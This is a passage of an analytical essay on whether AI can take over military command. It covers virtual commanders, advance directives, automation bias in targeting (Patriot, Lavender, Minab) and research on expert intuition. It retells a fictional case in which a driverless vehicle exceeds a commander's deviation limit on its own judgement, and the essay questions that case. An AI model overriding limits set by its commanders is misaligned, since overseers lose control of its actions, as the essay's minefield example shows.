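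*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) explains that the researchers wanted to test plans for large operations in simulations that run without people, but their existing simulations lacked a commander able to make decisions. Human commanders were also in short supply for the war games, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*. The virtual commander stands in for them, and its makers can adjust its personality, for example by making it as aggressive as Peng Dehuai, who commanded Chinese forces in the Korean War. It makes plans partly by recalling similar situations. The researchers limited its memory so that it forgets things as a person would.

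The project is therefore an attempt to imitate human commanders, including their weaknesses. EurAsian Times reports that the program identified new threats and planned against them without human help. This is some evidence that a machine can command in a simulation, but little evidence about real war, because a simulation's designers decide what can happen in it.

A more recent Chinese system has a smaller role, doing the work of an experienced staff officer and leaving command to people. CW Pakistan describes a March 2026 paper in which a team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defence Technology built language models into a command platform for battalions. The system combines battlefield reports and identifies the main dangers and the information commanders still lack.

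Official Chinese writers mostly insist on this division. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the Chinese military's official newspaper for articles asserting that human commanders keep the final authority over operations that use AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's overall coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so the number of these articles grew only somewhat faster. Lim cautions that the newspaper shows what the institution authorises, not what officers privately believe.

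Chinese officers differ on how much of command machines should take over. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* that a major general who heads the army's engineering university wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

Lim also describes distrust of generals as a motive for machine command, largely separate from the need for speed. Xi Jinping has purged most of China's top generals, and by January 2026 five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim sees the military's growing investment in AI as partly a bet that machines can make up for commanders whom Xi doesn't trust. A government might therefore hand decisions to machines because it considers them more loyal than generals, even if they are worse at fighting.

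The purges could also make the machines worse. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and systems that rely on their reports will take in the exaggerations. Lim thinks the problem is much smaller for systems that use mainly sensor data, such as those for finding targets. But a machine commander would also have to estimate whether a battalion could hold a bridge until Thursday night, and that estimate would depend on what the battalion's officers were willing to report.

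## The view that humans set the purpose and machines direct the fighting

Many people who expect machines to run battles still want humans in command. They propose that people set an operation's purpose and limits and keep the authority to stop it, while machines decide most of the rest. At the bridge, a brigade commander would decide that the division must get across and that nobody may shell the village, while a program placed the companies and committed the reserve. Lacey's "last order" is an extreme version in which people stop giving orders once the war begins, but other versions keep them involved for longer.

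### Command as a shared job

Military commanders already share part of their work. In *Command* (2019), the British sociologist Anthony King divides command into defining the mission, managing it and motivating the troops. King compares generals who led divisions in the twentieth century with more recent ones in Iraq and Afghanistan. He finds that commanders are still responsible for defining the mission themselves, but now share the management of it with deputies, staff officers and subordinate commanders because operations have become too complicated for one person.

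American targeting, which Defense One (2026) describes in six steps, is a good example. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units. Software could take over several of these steps and leave the commander's part intact.

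King's finding weakens the objection that an officer who leaves most decisions to others has stopped commanding. But it doesn't show that machines can share in command, since the people who share it now can object to a bad plan and answer for their part in it.

### Orders signed in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt starts from the limits of human attention. A cyber defence may act before anyone can read the alert, an underwater drone may cruise so long that its supervisor stops paying attention, and a swarm has too many members to follow. Devitt asks whether people could decide beforehand and still be responsible for what happens later.

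Devitt models the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, in which patients specify which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. Advance care directives appeared in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. An advance control directive would similarly specify what people would accept from a machine that nobody can supervise while it acts.

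A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would first put the system through many simulated missions. They would slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a directive covering:

- what the machine can do, and in what terrain and weather
- which missions it may carry out, and under what legal obligations
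- the commander's goals, values and appetite for risk
- who answers for which of its functions
- what it must record for later review

During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and act within them. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. Devitt argues that an army using an autonomous weapon should have a directive that explains why the weapon is justified, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is.

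This would change what makes a good commander. Devitt thinks courage under fire, endurance and self-control would matter less, while patience with detail and skill with probabilities would matter more. Judgement about unreliable information and the courage to accept responsibility would remain essential. So some of the qualities usually said to be uniquely human, especially drive under pressure, may be needed only for one way of commanding.

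Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging, since there is much evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

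That reply works for the torpedo example but not for the bridge example. When something happens that nobody foresaw, a relative or doctor reading a patient's directive can ask what the patient would have wanted. But Devitt's machine would not deviate from its authorised actions, so if the planners had never thought of the ford, the reserve would stay at the bridge while the enemy crossed upstream.

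### A detour without permission

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) allow the machine more freedom. They borrow Devitt's phrase but base their version on mission command. They argue that human *control* assumes close supervision over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In their view, a commander should instead give a machine an intent and some limits, as with a human subordinate. The machine could then divide the task further and delegate parts of it to other machines.

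They illustrate this with a fictional example. A wounded soldier needs surgery, and the threat from anti-aircraft weapons rules out a helicopter. The commander gives a driverless vehicle its mission by voice and chooses one of the three routes it offers. The vehicle must prioritise concealment over speed, and it must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time.

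Dust on the track gives away the vehicle's position, so the vehicle decides on its own to slow down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise an assessment that Robert Bunker made in 2020 of which principles of mission command can apply to machines:

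| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The new ratings describe what a machine could do if it worked as well as the fictional vehicle, and are not test results. Hepworth and colleagues also point out that researchers have measured how well people understand machines but have not even defined the machine's side of a shared understanding. Their "yes" for shared understanding means that the machine has a usable model of the mission and the commander can be confident in how it will behave.

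The remaining "no" may matter less than it seems. Mutual trust encourages human subordinates to take risks, because they expect their commander to support them if an honest decision turns out badly. A machine doesn't need that reassurance. It is more important that the commander's confidence in the machine is justified.

The two proposals differ over the detour. Devitt's machine stays within its authorised actions, whereas the vehicle exceeds a limit to serve the purpose behind it, much as the lieutenant colonel did by sending the reserve to the ford. This works out well in the story. But suppose the limit had been there to keep the vehicle out of a minefield that the commander knew about and the vehicle had no information about. The same reasoning could have killed the soldier. Orders to such a machine would have to distinguish limits it may exceed in an emergency from limits it may never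 exceed. Human officers can often tell the difference without being told, and a machine would have to demonstrate that it could too.

### Building intent into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University argue that human approval of a strike comes too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person approving the strike has few choices left. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the machine's speed. Annett and Giordano instead propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every automated decision.

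Their model sorts a machine's behaviour by frequency, *f*, meaning how quickly and how often it changes. Low frequencies represent lasting things such as the commander's intent and the rules of engagement. High frequencies represent reactions to local events. *A(f)* is the machine's own behaviour across this range, and *W(f)* is a weighting that people set according to priorities and acceptable risk. Applying the weighting to the behaviour gives what the machine actually does, *S(f)*. In the simplest case:

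S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

An army that wanted a cautious machine would turn down its quick reactions and leave its long-term objectives at full strength, just as a stereo's equaliser can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone.

How quickly something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. The engineers at the ford turned up without warning, and the division's survival depended on a quick response to them. A weighting that suppressed quick reactions could suppress the right one. A better weighting would have to pick out the events that bear on the purpose of the operation, which was most of the lieutenant colonel's job. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to derive *W(f)* from an order to hold a bridge, so their model is closer to a description of what the weighting must do than a method for producing it.

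Besides the weighting, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) calls for outputs that people can inspect, logs that they can audit, and compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses set thresholds of escalation. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, ranging from a person deciding with a machine's help to people having influence only beforehand, through design, testing and doctrine.

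Whether the human is still commanding then depends on who designs the constraints, as it did for the captain at the airfield. An officer who chooses and tests them is commanding in advance. If the officer inherits settings fixed by a contractor, the role is closer to what Pigeau and McCann call ineffectual command.

### Automation bias

Under all these proposals, people still have something to check, whether a directive, a recommended detour or an alert at a checkpoint. They may not check it well, because people tend to defer to machines, a tendency known as automation bias.

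The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an experiment on this in 1999. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable. The experiment shows that people checking a machine can fail to notice what it misses and can follow its wrong advice. But the participants were students with little at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to trained officers.

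Knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or a machine. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This somewhat supports Devitt's demand for long training, though the evidence comes from a survey task rather than combat.

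The best-known military cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado, whose identification signal was not working, as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), nobody ordered the system to fire on the F/A-18, but the crew made their launchers ready while it was in automatic mode, and it fired by itself.

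A human was in the loop for the Tornado and on the loop for the F/A-18, but neither arrangement saved the aircraft. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Automation bias was probably not the only cause, since the crews were expecting missile attacks and had poor information about friendly aircraft. People without automation might also have fired.

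Headquarters staffs have more time than a missile crew, but they too can defer too readily to machines. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the U.S. Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, quote an operations officer who said that under pressure it is easier "to edit than create". They fear a "minotaur drift", in which tired staffs gradually let a plan-drafting tool direct their thinking. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) adds that commanders develop intuition through practice, so those who defer to machines now may be less able to overrule them later.

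### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Barry and Wilcox's main example of this drift is Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, people reportedly took as little as 20 seconds to make some targeting decisions, and in practice only confirmed that the target was male. That check could not catch a man whom the program had marked by mistake.

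The figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972*, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They also described a sample check in which the program was wrong about one person in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' testimony is serious evidence of the 20-second reviews, but it doesn't establish how common they were.

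### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) counted over 13,000 targets in 38 days in the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave reporters the same figure, according to PBS News. This is a count of targets rather than strikes, and one target may take several weapons. The pace was higher early on, with about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), and more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

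These numbers are easier to judge against the 20-second review time reported from Gaza and a ten-minute review, which would give someone time to look at recent photographs and ask a question.

| Period | Targets a day | One every | Review at 20 seconds each | Review at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 days | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 1.9 hours a day | 57 hours a day |
| First 13 days | 462 | 3.1 minutes | 2.6 hours a day | 77 hours a day |
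| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |

One commander could personally approve every target at 20 seconds each, but ten-minute reviews would need a team. Fifty-seven hours of review would take about seven people working eight-hour shifts, and even the first day would have needed only 21. An army that can assemble thousands of targets could presumably find that many reviewers, so the number of targets didn't rule out careful review, provided the commander shared the work.

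Staff had less time to review some targets than others. The Free Press Journal reported that, according to Caine, more than 4,000 were "dynamic" targets that emerged in real time, an average of about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Staff could have reviewed many of the others before the aircraft took off, in some cases long before.

Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools turned hours or days of work into seconds, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. The public statistics don't include how long reviewers spent on each target or how many they rejected. Those figures would be much better evidence of the quality of the human decisions than the assurance that people made them.

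One target on the first day was a primary school in Minab, where an American missile killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound, and preliminary findings indicated that the targeting data was about nine years old. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the error. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September investigation by Bloomberg, which found that officials involved in an internal review also blamed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and the role of AI was unresolved.

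Final approval depends on the quality of the information the reviewer has, so whatever AI contributed, a longer look at the same file might not have helped. As Semafor pointed out, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. To see that the site had changed, someone had to compare old and new satellite images, which showed added walls and a separate entrance.

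In *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Burak Oktenli draws a more general lesson from the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The planners had settled the weapons, the targets and the number of bombs beforehand. Oktenli argues that armies should make the important judgements before an operation, when there is time to think, and that the 2026 campaign had shortened the time in which someone would have checked the data. Oktenli concedes that a few sites under years of surveillance are a much easier problem than thousands of targets.

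Minab only partly supports this view. The file on the school was an old judgement that nobody had updated, so deciding early can cause this kind of error. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence went unheeded, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), so lack of time may not have been the main problem. An advance control directive would have the same weakness as the file unless a person or the machine had to confirm, just before acting, that the directive's assumptions still held.

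### Delegating to soldiers and to software

Defenders of the middle view can reply that commanders have never approved every engagement. A brigade commander doesn't approve each rifle shot a battalion fires and may lose contact with the battalion for a day, but is still responsible for having given it the task. If letting a battalion commander act on the brigade commander's intent counts as command, letting a machine do so should too.

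This is a good reply to anyone who thinks command requires a human decision before every shot. The review times in Iran can show whether the promise that people make the final decisions was kept, but not whether anyone was in command. A general who had set the purpose and the limits, knew how the system behaved and could stop it would have been commanding even without looking at most of the targets.

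The comparison with human subordinates is weaker in other ways. A lieutenant colonel with an old map can see children in a playground and call off the attack, even if the order doesn't mention schools. A missile already flying towards coordinates can't do that, and a targeting program can do it only if it has recent information and is allowed to flag a problem. The Decoder reports a suggestion that software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. That would make the machine more like a subordinate who questions an order when the facts don't fit it.

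Copies of a program also tend to make the same mistakes, a problem Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose that a hundred units receive similar orders and that each human commander has a 1% chance of misreading them, independently of the others. On average one unit misreads its orders, and its neighbours can help correct the mistake. Now suppose that the same program leads all hundred units and has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it misread this kind of order. The average is still one unit, but there is a 99% chance that no unit misreads its orders and a 1% chance that all of them do.

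A general can deal with an unreliable lieutenant colonel by assigning the most important bridge to someone else. Reassigning the bridge doesn't help if the same program commands every battalion. The army would need several programs with different designs, or human officers commanding some battalions, and it would have to accept that they would sometimes interpret the general's orders differently.

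## Whether a commander's intuition is uniquely human and reliable

Keeping human officers in charge of some battalions protects an army from a flawed program only if the officers' judgement is good where the program's is bad. Many soldiers believe it is, because officers have experience and the intuition that comes from it, which technology lacks, according to U.S. Army doctrine. This belief combines two independent claims: that machines can't have anything like a commander's intuition, and that the intuition is good enough to rely on.

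### Clausewitz's glance

The classic account of a commander's intuition is in *On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. According to Clausewitz, three quarters of what a commander needs to know in war is hidden, and there is seldom time to find out more. A commander therefore needs *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance", which Clausewitz defines as the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would see only after long study. The phrase originally meant judging space and time by eye, but Clausewitz extended it to the "mental eye". The commander also needs resolution, the courage to act on what the glance has revealed.

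The commander at the bridge shows *coup d'oeil* by seeing at once that the engineers at the ford matter more than the order to hold the bridge, and resolution by sending the reserve to the ford without asking anyone.

Clausewitz writes of an "inner light" but doesn't explain how it works. Two twentieth-century theories of how expert intuition works have very different implications for machines.

### Embodied skill or stored patterns

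The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence does not consist of following rules. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) has one chapter on the role of the body in intelligent behaviour and another on how behaviour can be orderly without rules. With his brother Stuart, who worked on operations research, he then applied the idea to training. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a study that the U.S. Air Force paid for, describe how a pilot improves:

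- A novice follows rules about instrument readings.
- A competent pilot recognises patterns that only experience makes meaningful, such as being too high on the approach.
- A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in the light of a goal, but still needs a maxim to decide what to do.
- An expert needs no maxim, because each kind of situation calls up a response.
- A master is an expert in moments of complete absorption.

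Expert pilots reported that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. When they thought about what they were doing, they flew worse.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite an experiment that gave 24 people the same logic puzzle in two forms. 22 people solved it when it was about stamps on envelopes, but only 7 did when it was about arbitrary symbols. This is good evidence that familiarity helps people reason. It doesn't show that experts have no rules somewhere in their heads. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that they cannot prove this in principle, and say only that there is no experimental evidence for such rules.

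According to a summary of the brothers' later book, *Mind Over Machine* (1986), a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours. On this view, an officer knows how long a tired company takes to dig in partly from personal experience of being tired and of digging.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought intuition was much less mysterious. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines a gourmet cook who says she has no rules for how long to leave a dish in the oven and just uses her intuition. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation gives her access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer. He writes that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." People recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to list the features they go by. Simon also points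 to chess masters who play many weaker opponents at once. They move quickly, with hardly any analysis, and play only a little worse than in tournaments.

Simon thought computers could easily do the same with a large stock of rules that link cues to actions. One rule might be to consider moving the reserve if enemy engineers appear at an unguarded crossing.

Both theories hold that expertise depends on a large store of experience and that experts often can't explain their own judgements. They differ on whether anyone could write down what the expert knows. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a case that gives some support to each side. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular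 babies and identified the cues, including some missing from the medical literature and a few opposite to the signs in adults. The cues then went into a course for new nurses. So an expert's intuition can be written down at least in part, though reading it may not turn a novice into an expert.

This disagreement matters much less for machines that learn from examples. Dreyfus's best-known criticisms were of programs whose makers wrote the rules. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguish researchers who used computers to manipulate symbols from those who used them to model the brain and were mainly interested in learning. A network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to put the expert's knowledge into words. The success of such networks supports Dreyfus's view that written rules were the wrong approach, but it also means that the difficulty of writing rules is no longer a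 reason to rule machines out. The online article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over". Only his claim about the body and upbringing remains of his case against machines.

### What AlphaGo learned

The board game Go was a good test of that claim, because strong players often justify a move by saying it feels right, and the game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, first learned to predict strong players' moves by training on about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. One network suggested moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure looked ahead along the most promising lines. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Commentators at first took its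 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

AlphaGo fits Simon's account well, except that nobody wrote the rules linking cues to moves. DeepMind reported that its networks played quite strongly even without looking ahead, much like a chess master playing many opponents at once. A successor that started with only the rules of Go beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none, so a machine didn't need human examples either. AlphaGo is strong evidence that grasping a complicated position quickly, in a way nobody can fully explain, doesn't require a body.

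But Go suits machines much better than war does. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games. A program could replay the battle at the ford that often only in a simulation, which might model the river inaccurately. Lee won the fourth game after a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability, and the program played badly for some time afterwards. Learned patterns can fail in unfamiliar positions, for people as well as machines.

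### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the U.S. Army paid for a study of how experienced people make decisions when they have almost no time. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points where an officer could have done something else. Three of the incidents were stages of one fire at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with.

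| How the officers decided | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The officers relied on recognition at 81% of the decision points and, by their own estimates, made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute. They rarely felt that they were deciding anything. When the interviewers asked about alternatives, the officers usually couldn't think of any, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest some.

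Klein and colleagues based their recognition-primed decision model on these interviews. In Kahneman and Klein's version, a commander recognises the situation as typical of some kind, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out. The commander takes the action if it seems likely to work, changes it if it has a flaw, and moves on to the next most plausible action if no change will help. The lieutenant colonel might think of sending the reserve along the river road, picture the march, realise that enemy guns cover the road, and choose the track behind the ridge instead, without comparing three courses of action. Kahneman and Klein report that later studies found the same process in military command.

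AlphaGo did something similar when it proposed moves and looked ahead. The main difference is that it could use the rules of Go to work out exactly what position each move would produce, whereas the lieutenant colonel might be wrong about the track.

One officer in the study led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. Without knowing what was wrong, the officer ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think the cue was that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water didn't fit the normal pattern. A program with the right sensors could also detect such a mismatch. But the house had no such sensors, and the officer was there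 to sense the heat and quiet directly. A body can therefore be a very useful source of information, even if intuition doesn't depend on having one.

Recognition accounted for only 45% of the decisions at the pumping-station fire, compared with 87% at the other incidents. The officers had to deliberate, mostly in groups, and eventually brought in consultants. Experience helps least in situations nobody has met before, and defenders of human command often stress that war is full of them. The officers' strength at the pumping station was that they could reason and ask for help when intuition was not enough.

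The study shows how experienced officers decide, but tells us much less about how well they do it. Klein and colleagues didn't score the decisions, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents. They also relied on the officers' memories and didn't formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. Research on soldiers is fairly sparse. D'Alessio, Aitella and colleagues (2024), in *What about Military Decision-Making?*, found only 106 suitable articles from 1992 to 2023. Their search used a single phrase and excluded books, so more research exists, but the amount still seems small for a subject on which so many lives depend.

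### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their joint article, they say that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and they have long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. They also say that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

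When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would do in training and eventually in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein liken warfare to poker, because both are very uncertain but regular enough for good moves to improve the odds. They consider long-term political forecasting hopeless, because a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers. War involves both kinds of judgement, so whether to trust a commander's intuition depends on what the commander is judging.

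Many tactical judgements meet the conditions reasonably well. An officer can learn within a few exercises how long a company takes to dig in or whether a hedge will hide a vehicle, and usually finds out the same day whether the judgement was right. Decisions about a whole battle offer much less practice. An officer who took part in two large exercises a year for 20 years, and made ten important decisions in each, would make 400 such decisions, whereas chess masters are thought to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

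Exercises may also teach the wrong lessons, for example if the soldiers playing the enemy always attack in the same way. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments that do this. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. The doctor didn't wash between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and made the hunches come true. An enemy who leaves a bridge empty as bait misleads a commander in a similar way, but deliberately.

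Strategic decisions mostly fail both conditions. A general may direct one war in a lifetime, the results may take years to appear, and nobody can find out what a different plan would have achieved. Clausewitz thought *coup d'oeil* belonged more to tactics, and observed that officers who are resolute in junior posts often lose their resolve when they rise. Yet he also thought the head of an army needed an intuitive perception of the truth, because so many uncertain factors affect the decision that calculating the answer would be a problem worthy of Newton or Euler. He may well be right that generals have nothing better to go on, but that doesn't make their intuitions accurate.

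Machines face the same problem, since no amount of data will reveal regularities that don't exist. However, they have an advantage when regularities exist but are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the professionals in eight, and there was no real difference in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. In another study, statistical models of 29 clinicians' judgements nearly always diagnosed new patients better than the clinicians they were based on. A program that copied an officer's decisions might likewise repeat the officer's habitual mistakes but avoid those caused by tiredness or mood. But formulas need many similar cases, a measurable result and fairly stable conditions, and war may offer none of these.

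It is hard to maintain that a commander's intuition is both reliable and impossible for a machine. Reliable intuition depends on stable cues, and a machine with access to those cues might learn them too. Without stable cues, the officer is guessing. The best reply is that people often need fewer examples than machines do. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either, and an officer may learn more from one bad river crossing than a program would. That would give officers an advantage when examples are scarce, but only in how quickly they learn, and engineers could narrow that gap.

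### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov later told *The Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave reasons. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new warning system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he later put the odds that the alarm was false at about fifty-fifty.

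Petrov's judgement can't have been a skilled intuition about nuclear attacks, because nobody has practised on real ones. But he knew the warning system well, and much of his judgement was about that. His reasons were also clear enough for a programmer to use, for instance by making the software treat any small launch as doubtful until radar confirmed it. The designers hadn't done that, and Petrov thought of it in a few minutes with sirens going off. So the case shows that a person can supply a consideration that a machine's designers left out, and can think of an innocent explanation for an alarming fact. The second is abduction, which Hunter and Bowen think machine learning lacks. The case doesn't show that no machine could have done this, or that Petrov alone prevented a war, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

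The usual counterexample is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and received its civilian identification signal, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The Navy's investigators concluded that the recorded data were accurate and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort them. Kahneman and Klein call the incident a "catastrophic failure in expert decision making", and the Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

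The case shows that trained people can misread correct information, but not that the software should have made the decision. The displays made it hard to see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing, so their design may have contributed to the mistake. Software also makes mistakes, as in 2003, when the Patriot's software misidentified friendly aircraft. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the same airliner was not a threat. Two captains in the same navy reached opposite conclusions within the same few minutes, so neither can be assumed to be typical.

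Both cases are famous because of how they ended. Officers who believe a correct display don't become famous, and neither do those whose mistaken doubts do no harm. To find out whether human judgement improves on a warning system, we would need to know how often people correct its errors and how often they add their own.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 reports, ten of them wrong, and an officer catches nine of the ten. If the officer also rejects 5% of the 990 correct reports, this removes nine errors and adds about 50. If the officer rejects only 0.5% of them, this adds about five errors, and the army is better off. We can't tell from the cases of Petrov and the *Vincennes* which kind of officer is more common. Counting errors is also not enough, because a single false alarm that leads to a nuclear war is worse than any number of smaller mistakes.

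The two cases also make caution look better than it is, because someone who refused to believe any warning would have been right both times. In May 1987, also in the Gulf, the crew of the American frigate USS *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors.

### Judging an opaque machine

Some philosophers think AI will make commanders' intuition more necessary. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that nobody can fully trace how a large neural network gets from its inputs to its output, so nobody can list all the mistakes it might make or write rules that cover them. Someone still has to decide whether to use the network, for what, and within what limits. Wood and Rebera conclude that this takes practical judgement, which comes from character and experience and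 lets a person see what matters in a particular situation. They compare a good operator to an animal handler, who can't see inside the animal's head but knows from small signs what it is about to do.

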